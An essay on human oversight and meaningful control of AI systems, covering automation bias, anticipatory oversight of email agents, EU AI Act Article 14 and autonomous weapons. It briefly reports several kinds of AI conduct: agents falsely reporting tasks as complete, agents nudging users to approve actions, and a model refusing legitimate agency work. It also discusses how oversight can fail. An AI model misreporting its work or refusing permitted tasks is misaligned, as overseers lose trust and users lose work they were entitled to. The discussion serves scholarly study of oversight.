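People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and they should be given that authority only over what they are able to control. A driver may have final authority over a car but be unable to control it because the alarm comes at the last second or her skills have faded from lack of practice. A manager who signs whatever list of candidates the software produces has authority over hiring but has not put himself in a position to exercise it.

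The fourth property is explicit links between what the machine does and people who are aware of their responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they will answer for it. Afterwards, investigators should be able to trace an outcome back to the human decisions behind it. For example, a car that pulls over at someone else's accident should remind its driver of the duty to help. Hiring software should explain a score by connecting what the applicant did in the interview with what the job requires.

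Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the properties necessary but not sufficient. Each comes in degrees, and they leave the question of how much is enough to case-by-case study. The backward link is the hardest to provide when a component is opaque. Investigators can find out who chose the training data and who approved the release, but they may not be able to tell which of those choices produced a particular score. The third property is easier to check, because researchers can measure whether drivers given four seconds' warning manage to take over.

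### People further from the machine

People further from the machine than drivers and managers also oversee it. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) looks for principles that would suit any autonomous system. He compared work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, added five related approaches to human control, and consulted six experts about which approaches to include. He then broke the approaches into their elements and combined these into general principles and a framework that arranges people by how close they are to the machine.

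Elements that recur in his comparison include an identifiable person with the knowledge and ability to act, and a chain of control that extends to designers, regulators and society. These more distant people exercise control by deliberately revising the design or the rules, whereas a driver gains control through training and experience. The comparison also shows why the same arrangement won't suit every field. A surgical robot usually follows the surgeon's hands, so it is clear who controls it. When software recommends a diagnosis, it is less clear who decides and whether that person can reasonably disagree with the recommendation.

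Mary Cummings, one of the critics Calvert discusses, thinks human control of automation is worth little because people make too many mistakes with it. She wants authorities to certify machines for the tasks they do better than people. Calvert replies that certification is a form of control and that the certifier is one of the humans in the chain. This seems right, but a certifier needs good evidence about how the machine behaves, and opacity makes that evidence hard to get.

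He also treats value sensitive design as a set of enabling principles, because it does not directly concern control. This is the weak claim for the method. Designers can use it to find out which reasons a system should follow, but somebody still has to supply the control.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Most oversight today is reactive, meaning people intervene while a system acts or afterwards. Its best-known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when better evidence is available. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied this bias with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). People with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong instructions even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

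Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions from an AI system, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

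| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. The middle column matters too, because overseers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose that a system is right with probability a, that its overseer corrects a wrong output with probability c, and that she spoils a right one with probability d. Oversight makes the final decisions more accurate only if

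(1 − a) × c > a × d

which is the same as

a < c / (c + d)

For the most experienced radiologists, c is 0.455 and d is 0.177, so their oversight would improve on the suggestions only if the system was right less than 72 per cent of the time. Adding a human can therefore make a fairly accurate system worse. The rates would probably change with a better system, though, and some errors matter more than others. An overseer who caught the few cancers the system missed might be worth having even if she lowered the overall accuracy.

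An overseer who reviews an AI system's outputs one at a time may not notice that they are discriminatory. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. When the advice was fair, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still had some effect. A company that wants fair hiring therefore has reason to make its software fairer before relying on managers to oversee it.

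Overseers do sometimes catch errors in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had caused their software to display some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could judge the score against other information. A manager who sees only a list of applicants who passed has no such information. Judging by these studies, an overseer needs independent evidence as well as the formal authority to override the system.

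Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable because an agency can point to the human who has the last word. Before adopting an algorithm, he would require an agency to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case. His test still allows for human overseers, and the child-welfare workers might well pass it, though the manager who signs the list would fail.

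### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the overseer may take the blame, even if they had little control over the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blamed person instead protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators reasonably thought the valve was closed, and early accounts put much of the blame on them.

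After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the safety operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She is a less clear case than the plant's operators, because she was looking at her phone when she could have been watching the road. Still, Uber had given her a monotonous task that people are known to do badly. Her fault explains why she was blamed, but it does not show that she should have been the only one blamed.

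The third property, the ordering of responsibility, authority and ability, is meant to rule this out. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say explicitly that humans should not serve as ethical or legal scapegoats. The property suggests that before blaming the remote worker in Michigan who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, investigators would need to know how clear the picture was, how long the worker had to look at it, and how many other queries were waiting.

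### Setting the terms in advance

Reactive oversight becomes even harder when an agent takes many small steps. The research leader's agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each one, she is doing the job herself again, but if she looks only at monthly totals, she learns of a harm only after it has built up. Baum and colleagues therefore propose adding anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the rules and limits before the agent acts and revises them afterwards.

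Baum and colleagues start from Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machinery. The supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result. Monitoring is the step people do worst over long periods, and it defeats the purpose of having an autonomous agent. So Baum and colleagues move most of the effort to planning and teaching before the work and learning after it.

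A manager can delegate to a human assistant in much the same way, but a new assistant picks up the office's unwritten expectations from colleagues, and the manager can ask whether he understands why something matters. The research leader cannot count on either with an AI agent, so she has to write down the distal reasons (the broader commitments behind single actions) that a human colleague would have absorbed.

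Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which for the research leader might look like this:

- Purposes: keep correspondence moving and protect time for research and teaching.
- Boundaries on what the agent may do: it may turn down journalists, but it may not send out unpublished manuscripts.
- Considerations to weigh when no rule settles the case: supervising students matters even when they ask at short notice.
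- Triggers for handing a decision back: ask her before declining the same student twice.

The last kind reintroduces reactive oversight on terms she has chosen beforehand. Much of the rest comes from her roles, whether or not she remembers to write it down.

The work then cycles through three phases. In the specification phase she writes the agenda, perhaps testing a draft on simulated messages. In the action phase the agent works under it. In the inspection phase she reads what the agent did, looking for patterns as well as single mistakes, and revises the agenda. Suppose the agenda had not mentioned manuscripts and the agent had forwarded one to half a dozen correspondents. Each had a sensible reason to see it, but she would not have accepted sharing it with so many people. When she inspects the agent's work, she learns that she holds a stricter view of confidentiality than she had put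 into words.

For this oversight to work, the software must do three things. It must represent reasons in a way that allows for exceptions and lets one reason outweigh another, because a closed list of rules would lose these essential features. It must keep records that a person can read across many actions in a reasonable time. When that person changes a consideration, the software must apply the change soon, without the whole system being retrained.

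### Four failures and who answers for them

Something can go wrong at each stage, and Baum and colleagues link each failure to a party who should answer for it. The examples here are invented.

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | She never wrote that students take priority | The research leader |
| Translation: the system does not turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | The software reduces "students matter" to a limit of two meetings a week | The provider |
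| Compliance: the agent does not follow the agenda as it works | It forwards a manuscript despite a clear ban | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody reads the agent's record against the agenda | The pattern of refusals sits in an unread log | The research leader, or the provider if the log is unreadable |

Harm may also occur when everyone has done their part. For example, a confidential draft might leak through a kind of exchange that nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues apply what the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, one of the team, calls strict moral answerability to such cases. Someone who is answerable owes an explanation to the people with standing to demand one, such as the colleague whose draft leaked. This answerability is strict because it does not depend on fault. The leader cannot refuse to answer, but she might justify what happened, or admit that something went wrong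 and show why she was not to blame.

David Shoemaker has objected that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that nobody can respond to a harm they could not foresee. Kiener replies that there are two sorts of opportunity. The leader had no chance to stop this leak, but she had earlier chances to take precautions against leaks in general, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaks.

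This reply adequately explains why she owes her colleague an account. It does not close the responsibility gap as critics of autonomous machines usually describe it, because in the faultless case there is still nobody to blame. Baum and colleagues accept this and claim only to guarantee that somebody must answer. The provider may also have to answer fully, since they think two parties can share responsibility without dividing it between them.

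This could create a new crumple zone, because the person who first has to explain a failure often gets blamed for it, even if being answerable is different from being at fault. An employee who has to use an agent her employer bought, under an agenda that company policy largely sets, should worry about this. Answerability without fault fits her case only if her employer and the provider have to answer too.

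The most immediate objection to the scheme is that it gives an illusion of control. Agendas, logs and revision histories look like oversight even when nobody is overseeing the agent, and a company could produce them mainly to satisfy an inspector. Baum and colleagues reply that an agenda made up of reasons can be distinguished from a compliance form, that reading records for patterns can be distinguished from filing them, and that the principal stays answerable however neat the paperwork is. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion, and claim only that it makes the illusion easier to identify. Someone still has to examine the records. The student whose requests keep failing may see only a series of polite refusals. To challenge them, she needs access to the record and a recognised right to complain, both of which Baum and colleagues say institutions must supply.

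### Who interprets the agenda

An agenda is a set of requirements, and premise 3 of the argument was that a system built to its requirements acts on them in new situations. Anticipatory oversight again raises the question of whether that premise holds, because a language model has to apply "students matter even when they ask at short notice" to each email. If the model has learned a slightly different idea of what matters, the leader can write an excellent agenda and still get the wrong behaviour.

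Baum and colleagues say that an agenda is only a statement of intent if no mechanism makes the agent respond to it. They also cite evidence that language models do well on tidy ethical puzzles but struggle to pick out the morally relevant features of messy situations. An inbox is one such situation. Another study they cite tested live agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including reporting a task as complete when it was not. Baum and colleagues conclude that current systems do not seem to meet their three demands in any serious sense, and that people should postpone high-risk uses until systems do.

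The demand for reasons with exceptions makes the difficulty worse. A short program can enforce a ban on attachments, whereas "be careful with unpublished work, but don't hold up a close collaborator" requires interpretation that such a program cannot provide. The more faithfully an agenda expresses what the leader cares about, the more it depends on the opaque component to interpret it.

Inspection is meant to catch the misunderstandings, but checking only a sample of messages can miss all of them. Suppose the agent handles 1,600 messages in a week and misreads the agenda in one out of every 200, or eight in all. If the leader reads a random tenth of the messages, 160 that week, the chance that she sees none of the eight mistakes is about 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. She might well then conclude that all was in order.

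She could learn more by testing the agent directly. Baum and colleagues say that an agent tracks an agenda if its behaviour changes when the agenda does. She could give two copies of the agent the same week of old messages, remove the line about students from one copy's agenda, and compare what they would have sent. If the replies to students were the same, the line had no effect. If they differed in the right way, she would have some evidence of tracking for messages of that kind. This test is much easier to run on an email agent than on a car, and it requires no understanding of the network, but it covers only the considerations she has thought to write down.

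### What OpenClaw users changed between runs

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how people oversee their own agents in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to pick out first-hand accounts and label each one with the value at stake, the part of the agent involved, whether the agent had met the value, and any outcome the user reported. That left 73,093 posts and comments for the main analysis.

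Users were mostly satisfied with what the agent delivered and dissatisfied with having to supervise it. The user's value was met in 67.7 per cent of posts about how well the agent had done a task, but in 29.4 per cent of posts about the work of watching and checking it. Supervision scored poorly in all six groups of values that the researchers compared, from affordability to security.

Users rarely gave up between runs. After a failure, they changed the underlying model, moved the agent to another host, or asked less of it. Some switched to a plan with predictable costs. Others limited the agent's access from the start, for example by running it on a rented server where it could not see their files. But many gave the agent more access even when nothing had gone wrong. One user was arranging a phone number and a funded debit card for the agent.

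Ma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often lump together. A gate is a limit the user sets once, such as one user's rule that "nothing sends without a human". A record lets the user check the work afterwards. A request interrupts a run and waits for an answer. Users were content with gates and records but complained about requests, usually because the agent asked again about a step they had already approved or because the question appeared on a screen nobody was watching.

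Users preferred to oversee the agent before and after the run, which fits the case for anticipatory oversight fairly well. The evidence gives less support to the normative agenda, because the conditions users set concerned the choice of model, spending, access, approvals and installation. A computer can enforce most of these without weighing any reasons, and they barely address values such as loyalty to one's students.

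The evidence is limited because people who post about a new agent on Reddit are early adopters with something to report, and Ma and colleagues could not tell how many posts came from the same person. Six people checked the model's labels on 400 posts and agreed with at least 90 per cent of them in each category, but they could see the labels while they decided, and the researchers had used the same posts to develop the categories. Nobody checked what the agents had done, so an agent's unnoticed mistake could count as a success.

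### Proposals for agent interfaces

Several of these complaints are about interfaces, which designers can change without understanding the model underneath. Ma and colleagues propose a spending limit that the agent cannot exceed, because an alert comes after the money is spent. They want agents to start with narrow access that users deliberately widen, and approvals to last as long as the user intended. They would also let the user write a test for when a task is complete, so that the agent does not judge its own work. All of these controls should be in place when the agent is installed, since people who can't use a command line will not set them up.

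Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and found six patterns worth considering. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, they suggest that regulators could require some interface features by law, as they already require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails.

| Pattern | What it offers the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A trace of the agent's steps, live or afterwards | The stated reasoning may not be what produced the action |
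| Transfer of control | A way to pause the agent or take over | Some actions may be half finished |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, such as a bank's | People get distracted while they watch |
| Custom rules | A say in how the agent acts and when it must ask | Rules can be ambiguous, and the agent may nudge people to approve |
| Editable memory | A chance to correct what the agent has stored | Developers can bury the controls in a menu |
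| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent is working in a closed environment, and of whether that environment is secure | A poor measure may make a leaking sandbox look sound |

Developers already have commercial reasons to offer some of these features, because they make agents more pleasant to use. Feng and colleagues therefore want regulators to start with features that developers tend to neglect, especially information about whether a sandbox is still secure. They also want independent evaluators to check that each feature works as it appears to. This is especially important for the pause button, because it could stop the display while an action already under way continues, leaving the user with less control than she thinks.

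Watch mode is the weakest of the six because it requires users to do what the flight-simulator participants did badly. Editable memory and custom rules seem more promising because they let users act when they have time to think.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for the systems that it classes as high-risk, which include software for screening job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. In particular, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

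- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, the two articles come close to the third property, that responsibility should match authority and ability. They also go beyond the original tracking and tracing conditions, which do not require that anyone be able to step in. Under Article 14, someone must be able to stop an agent even if it serves its owner well.

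The duty about automation bias looks weak given the evidence, because it requires only awareness, and radiologists already know that software makes mistakes. A provider could help an overseer more by giving her independent information, as the child-welfare workers had, and by measuring how many planted errors she catches. The article's requirement that oversight be effective could support such a test, but it doesn't set a minimum detection rate.

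Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. For example, readable records help overseers monitor the system, and triggers that hand control back help them intervene. Writing the agenda could fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26, while the provider would have to build a system that can follow one. Baum and colleagues leave open whether an agent that fails their three demands would also break the law, because Article 14 ties its measures to each system's risks and context. It is also uncertain whether writing an elaborate agenda might modify the system so much that the law would treat the deployer as the provider.

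The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Cars fall mostly outside Article 14 because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-approval law, and an assistant that answers a research leader's email would probably not count as high-risk.

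## Autonomous weapons as a test of the argument

The AI Act does not apply to systems that armed forces use only for military purposes, so Article 14 does not require that anyone be able to stop an autonomous weapon. Such weapons are the hardest case for the argument about value sensitive design because their mistakes kill people, an enemy will try to provoke those mistakes, and designers can hardly consult the people in the line of fire.

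Umbrello (2021) argues in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* that even a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself can be under meaningful human control, provided that people control it at two levels. He adds that he is not recommending that anyone build one.

### Control through planning and through design

The first level is military command. Umbrello bases his account of it on Merel Ekelhof's 2019 description of a conventional air strike on a military compound. Before take-off, the pilot receives a briefing on the target, its coordinates, the estimated harm to civilians, the recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather. The forecast is for cloud and heavy rain that night, so the pilot will not see the compound. He flies to the area from which his bombs can reach it. The onboard computer suggests when to release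 them, he agrees, and the bombs steer themselves by GPS.

Umbrello concludes that this pilot has little meaningful control, although he is in the loop. The control belongs to the military as an organisation, whose specialists chose the target and estimated the harm beforehand. An autonomous weapon would operate under similar plans, so in his view it would never have the "full" autonomy that worries people.

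The second level is design, where Umbrello adopts the tracking and tracing conditions. Engineers must make the weapon respond to the reasons of the people who plan and command the operation, and somebody must understand the weapon and accept responsibility for it. The two levels depend on each other because planners tell designers which aims and legal limits to build for, and designers tell planners what the weapon can do. Umbrello writes that without good design, planners are left with "an opaque and nebulous lethal tool".

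His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Military plans limit what any soldier or machine may do in an operation.
2. In a planned air strike, the pilot adds so little control that replacing him with a machine would lose almost none.
3. Designers can make a weapon respond to the planners' reasons, and can ensure that somebody understands it and answers for it.
4. If planners choose only such weapons, and only for suitable operations, the operation is under meaningful human control even when nobody approves the individual strike.

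Umbrello applies this to a weapon that kills civilians. If the deaths fall within the estimate that planners lawfully accepted, investigators can trace them to the briefing. If the weapon kills far more people than estimated, investigators should ask whether its designers made it as responsive as possible to the planners' intentions. If they did not, the weapon was never a legitimate choice, and using it was unlawful.

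The second step is the weakest. Ekelhof's pilot matters little because other people had already picked the compound and looked up its coordinates, and the bombs don't select targets. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. Planners can then approve only a kind of target and an area to search. The air strike shows that a human in the cockpit is not enough for control, but it doesn't show that planning is enough when the weapon makes a choice that planners used to make.

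Umbrello concedes that control through planning may be insufficient for weapons on the ground, which face changing situations at close range, but he hopes that better design can make up for this. He therefore opposes a blanket ban and suggests that states restrict particular types of weapon.

### What a commander would have to know

Roorda made a similar claim for the command level in 2016. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report it, he argued that no human needs to take part in the attack itself if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. A commander who follows the procedure will use the weapon only where it behaves as she intends. If she uses it elsewhere, she makes a conscious and culpable decision and investigators can trace the result to her, so neither case leaves a responsibility gap.

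Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an attack from far away and well in advance, and that people become responsible partly through the duties institutions give them. But they deny that existing procedures will be enough for any future weapon, because a commander can follow a procedure without being able to understand what she is launching. Roorda's two cases leave out the commander who uses a weapon in the wrong place by honest mistake.

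An invented example shows how easily this could happen. A weapon searches a district for rocket launchers. In trials it attacked 95 per cent of launchers and mistook 1 per cent of civilian trucks for launchers.

| District | Launchers | Civilian trucks | Launchers attacked | Trucks attacked | Share of attacks that hit civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20 | 200 | 19 | 2 | 10% |
| Busy | 20 | 2,000 | 19 | 20 | 51% |

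The weapon is equally accurate in both districts, but in the busy one most of its attacks hit civilians. A careful commander who knew the traffic could allow for this, but not for a change in the error rate itself. Suppose farmers in the quiet district have begun to carry long irrigation pipes, and the learned component mistakes 10 per cent of their trucks for launchers. It would attack 20 trucks there too, and nothing in her briefing would have led her to expect this.

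Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on his list:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that humans operate, and whether civilians may be nearby;
- whether it can comply with the laws of war in this particular place;
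- whether the mission may require closer human supervision;
- whether she or her staff could deactivate it immediately;
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over;
- how well its human operators are trained.

Saxon thought all this would add considerably to what he called "the General's already taxed mental capacity". Good staff work could deal with much of it. Opacity undermines the second item most, because whether a weapon can distinguish a launcher from a farm truck depends on what its learned component has learned. The fourth item adds the power to stop the weapon, which the tracing condition leaves out.

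The other half of the tracing condition is also at risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who rely on computers to make decisions may feel less responsible for the results. A regulation can assign responsibility to a commander without making her see the weapon's actions as hers, so they recommend training. Saxon also warned that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgment armed forces consider acceptable.

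### Stakeholders on the other side

At the design level, Umbrello assumes that somebody can understand the weapon. He says that when a commander cannot see why it acts as it does, its designers, its programmers or the military may know what is happening in the "black box". He made the same suggestion about smart homes, and in both cases it fails for learned components. Testing is also harder than for cars. By the formula for clean records, 300 faultless trials would rule out only error rates above about 1 per cent, and only if the enemy behaved like the one in the trials.

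Designers also have to decide whose values to build in. Umbrello names commanders, planners, programmers and specialists in proportionality, the legal requirement that harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage. He wants the military and industry to work together more closely so that designers can treat these people as stakeholders. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), he proposes a modified form of value sensitive design as the way to put the two-level account into practice.

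By the founders' definition, though, the civilians in the district and the enemy's soldiers are indirect stakeholders, and they have more at stake than anyone in the planning room. Designers cannot simply invite them to a workshop. An enemy soldier would want the weapon to fail, and what he learned there would help him defeat it. If designers treated his strong opposition as a value dam, they could never build any weapon.

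The laws of war are the obvious substitute for interviewing the people affected, since they protect civilians and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. But someone still has to turn the law into design requirements, and how well that is done depends partly on who takes part. Planners who have never tried to surrender to a machine may not ask what it would recognise as surrender. Designers could consult medical staff, former prisoners and people who lived under bombardment in earlier wars. They could also ask their own soldiers how an enemy's version of the weapon ought to behave. These people might raise cases like that of the farmer with the pipes, even though none of them is in his position.

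Even a good requirement would then depend on a learned component. A weapon that has to recognise raised hands has the same problem as the car that has to distinguish a man waving it on from a man swatting a wasp.

### A human decision for each attack

Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell reject control through planning alone. They hold that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. At the third level of Noel Sharkey's scale of autonomy, which Umbrello reproduces, a program selects a target and a human has to approve the attack. At the fourth, the human has only a limited time to veto it, and at the fifth, no human is involved. Asaro and O'Connell's requirement excludes the fifth level and probably the fourth, because a person who fails to veto an attack in time hasn't decided to start it.

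The requirement would help in the busy district. Someone who looked at a picture before each attack might see that the supposed launcher was a farm truck. The requirement would also stop a single software error from causing twenty deaths before anybody noticed.

However, Ekelhof's pilot made a near-time decision, and he couldn't see through the clouds. An operator who approves a stream of targets without independent information may defer to the machine as readily as the radiologists did. Some defences, such as those against incoming missiles, may leave no time for a human decision.

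In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) propose applying the stricter levels of human control by default, because people are uncertain how autonomous weapons will behave, and relaxing them only where specific rules allow. For example, human supervision with the ability to override the weapon's choices might be enough if the weapon only defends against objects and works in a sufficiently structured setting. This compromise suits opaque weapons better than a universal requirement or none, since it puts the burden of proof on those who want less control.

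### The objection to any machine that kills

Some critics would reject even a weapon that never mistook a truck for a launcher, because they think it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide that a human being will die. The Holy See has taken this position at the UN. One reason, given by Amoroso and Tamburrini, is that only moral agents should make decisions about people's lives in war, and a machine cannot understand what a person loses by being killed.

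Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the victims of war have never received much individual attention. A gunner who shells a position knows nothing about the soldiers in it, and an anti-tank mine goes off without a human decision at that moment. A critic might answer that a human at least chose the gunner's target, and that mines are a poor model. The two sides disagree about whether the victim is owed a human decision about her own case, or only a careful human decision to use the weapon.

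Meaningful human control cannot settle this objection, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven designed their account to keep people responsible. Umbrello calls some arguments about dehumanisation and dignity convincing but sets them aside, so his conclusion that "full" autonomy is not the problem covers only control and responsibility. Value sensitive design cannot settle the objection either, because the objection is to the product itself. For the same reason, van de Poel's hierarchy could not settle whether to build a battery cage.

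### What governments require

United States policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than "meaningful human control". A Defense Department directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment. It also requires realistic testing and, for many such weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control.

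Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control. "Meaningful" therefore sets a minimum, however vague, whereas "appropriate" lets the department decide how much control is enough.

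The two phrases also use different nouns, "judgment" in the American directive and "control" in "meaningful human control". A commander can exercise judgment once, when she launches the weapon, and have no influence on it afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a 2014 comment by Vignard that "judgment" is "more passive" than "control", and that meaningful human control implies human responsibility for each individual attack. On that reading, a weapon that hunts launchers for a day after one careful decision could satisfy the American requirement without being under meaningful human control. The two requirements are closer on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own theory, which also allows control from a distance. The American directive could then produce meaningful control if officials insisted on good evidence about how the weapon behaves.

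No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them. States have discussed further rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already covers mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

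Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Brazil, Austria and five other states had formally proposed treaty negotiations. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) points out. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, which needs only a majority, had backed negotiations.

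The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons bears on opacity, but it might still allow a weapon whose workings nobody could explain if tests showed what it would do. The treaty would need a standard for such tests, and the experts have until 2028 to propose one.

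### When the developer and the military disagree

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the US military's use of its Claude models. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, had demanded that suppliers accept "any lawful use". A few hours before the statement appeared, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X, as Common Dreams reported, that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement".

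The two sides may have agreed less than this suggests. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, meant weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the choice of targets. The weapon that hunts for launchers has some human involvement if a commander's decision to launch it counts, but it still chooses its own targets.

In March the department issued two orders excluding Anthropic from its supply chain. A federal court in California set one aside in August because the law behind it covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was enough under the second law, because the majority counted it as "manipulating" the product. The judges did not doubt the company's good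 intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Building values into a product so that users cannot easily remove them is close to what value sensitive design recommends. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

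The courts were interpreting procurement law and did not decide whose reasons a system ought to follow when its developer and deployer disagree. The tracking condition also leaves that question open.

The military has a good case for having control itself. Commanders answer to an elected government, know the operation, and need to know what their equipment will do. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the Department of War feared for lives if a model refused during an operation. Models learn such refusals in training, so a commander may be unable to predict when one will occur. The evidence also included a claim that Anthropic had told the department that a potential operation would violate the company's terms. This is hard to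 reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular operations, unless the objection came after his statement.

Anthropic's case on weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. If he is right, such a weapon would not dependably follow even the military's reasons. A developer who knows this and supplies the system anyway resembles the programmers who understand a weapon's limits but consider its use somebody else's responsibility. Even people who think a company's values should carry no weight have reason to take this warning seriously. Surveillance is more purely a conflict of values, because Amodei objected to that use even if the system worked.

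The best answer seems to depend on timing. Before a sale, a developer should be free to refuse uses it considers wrong or unsafe, and to say so publicly. Once both sides have agreed on its purpose, the system should follow the deployer's lawful reasons within limits the deployer has seen and tested. Where possible, engineers should enforce those limits outside the model, for instance by not connecting it to the controls that release a weapon. A commander can plan around a missing connection much more easily than around an unforeseen refusal.

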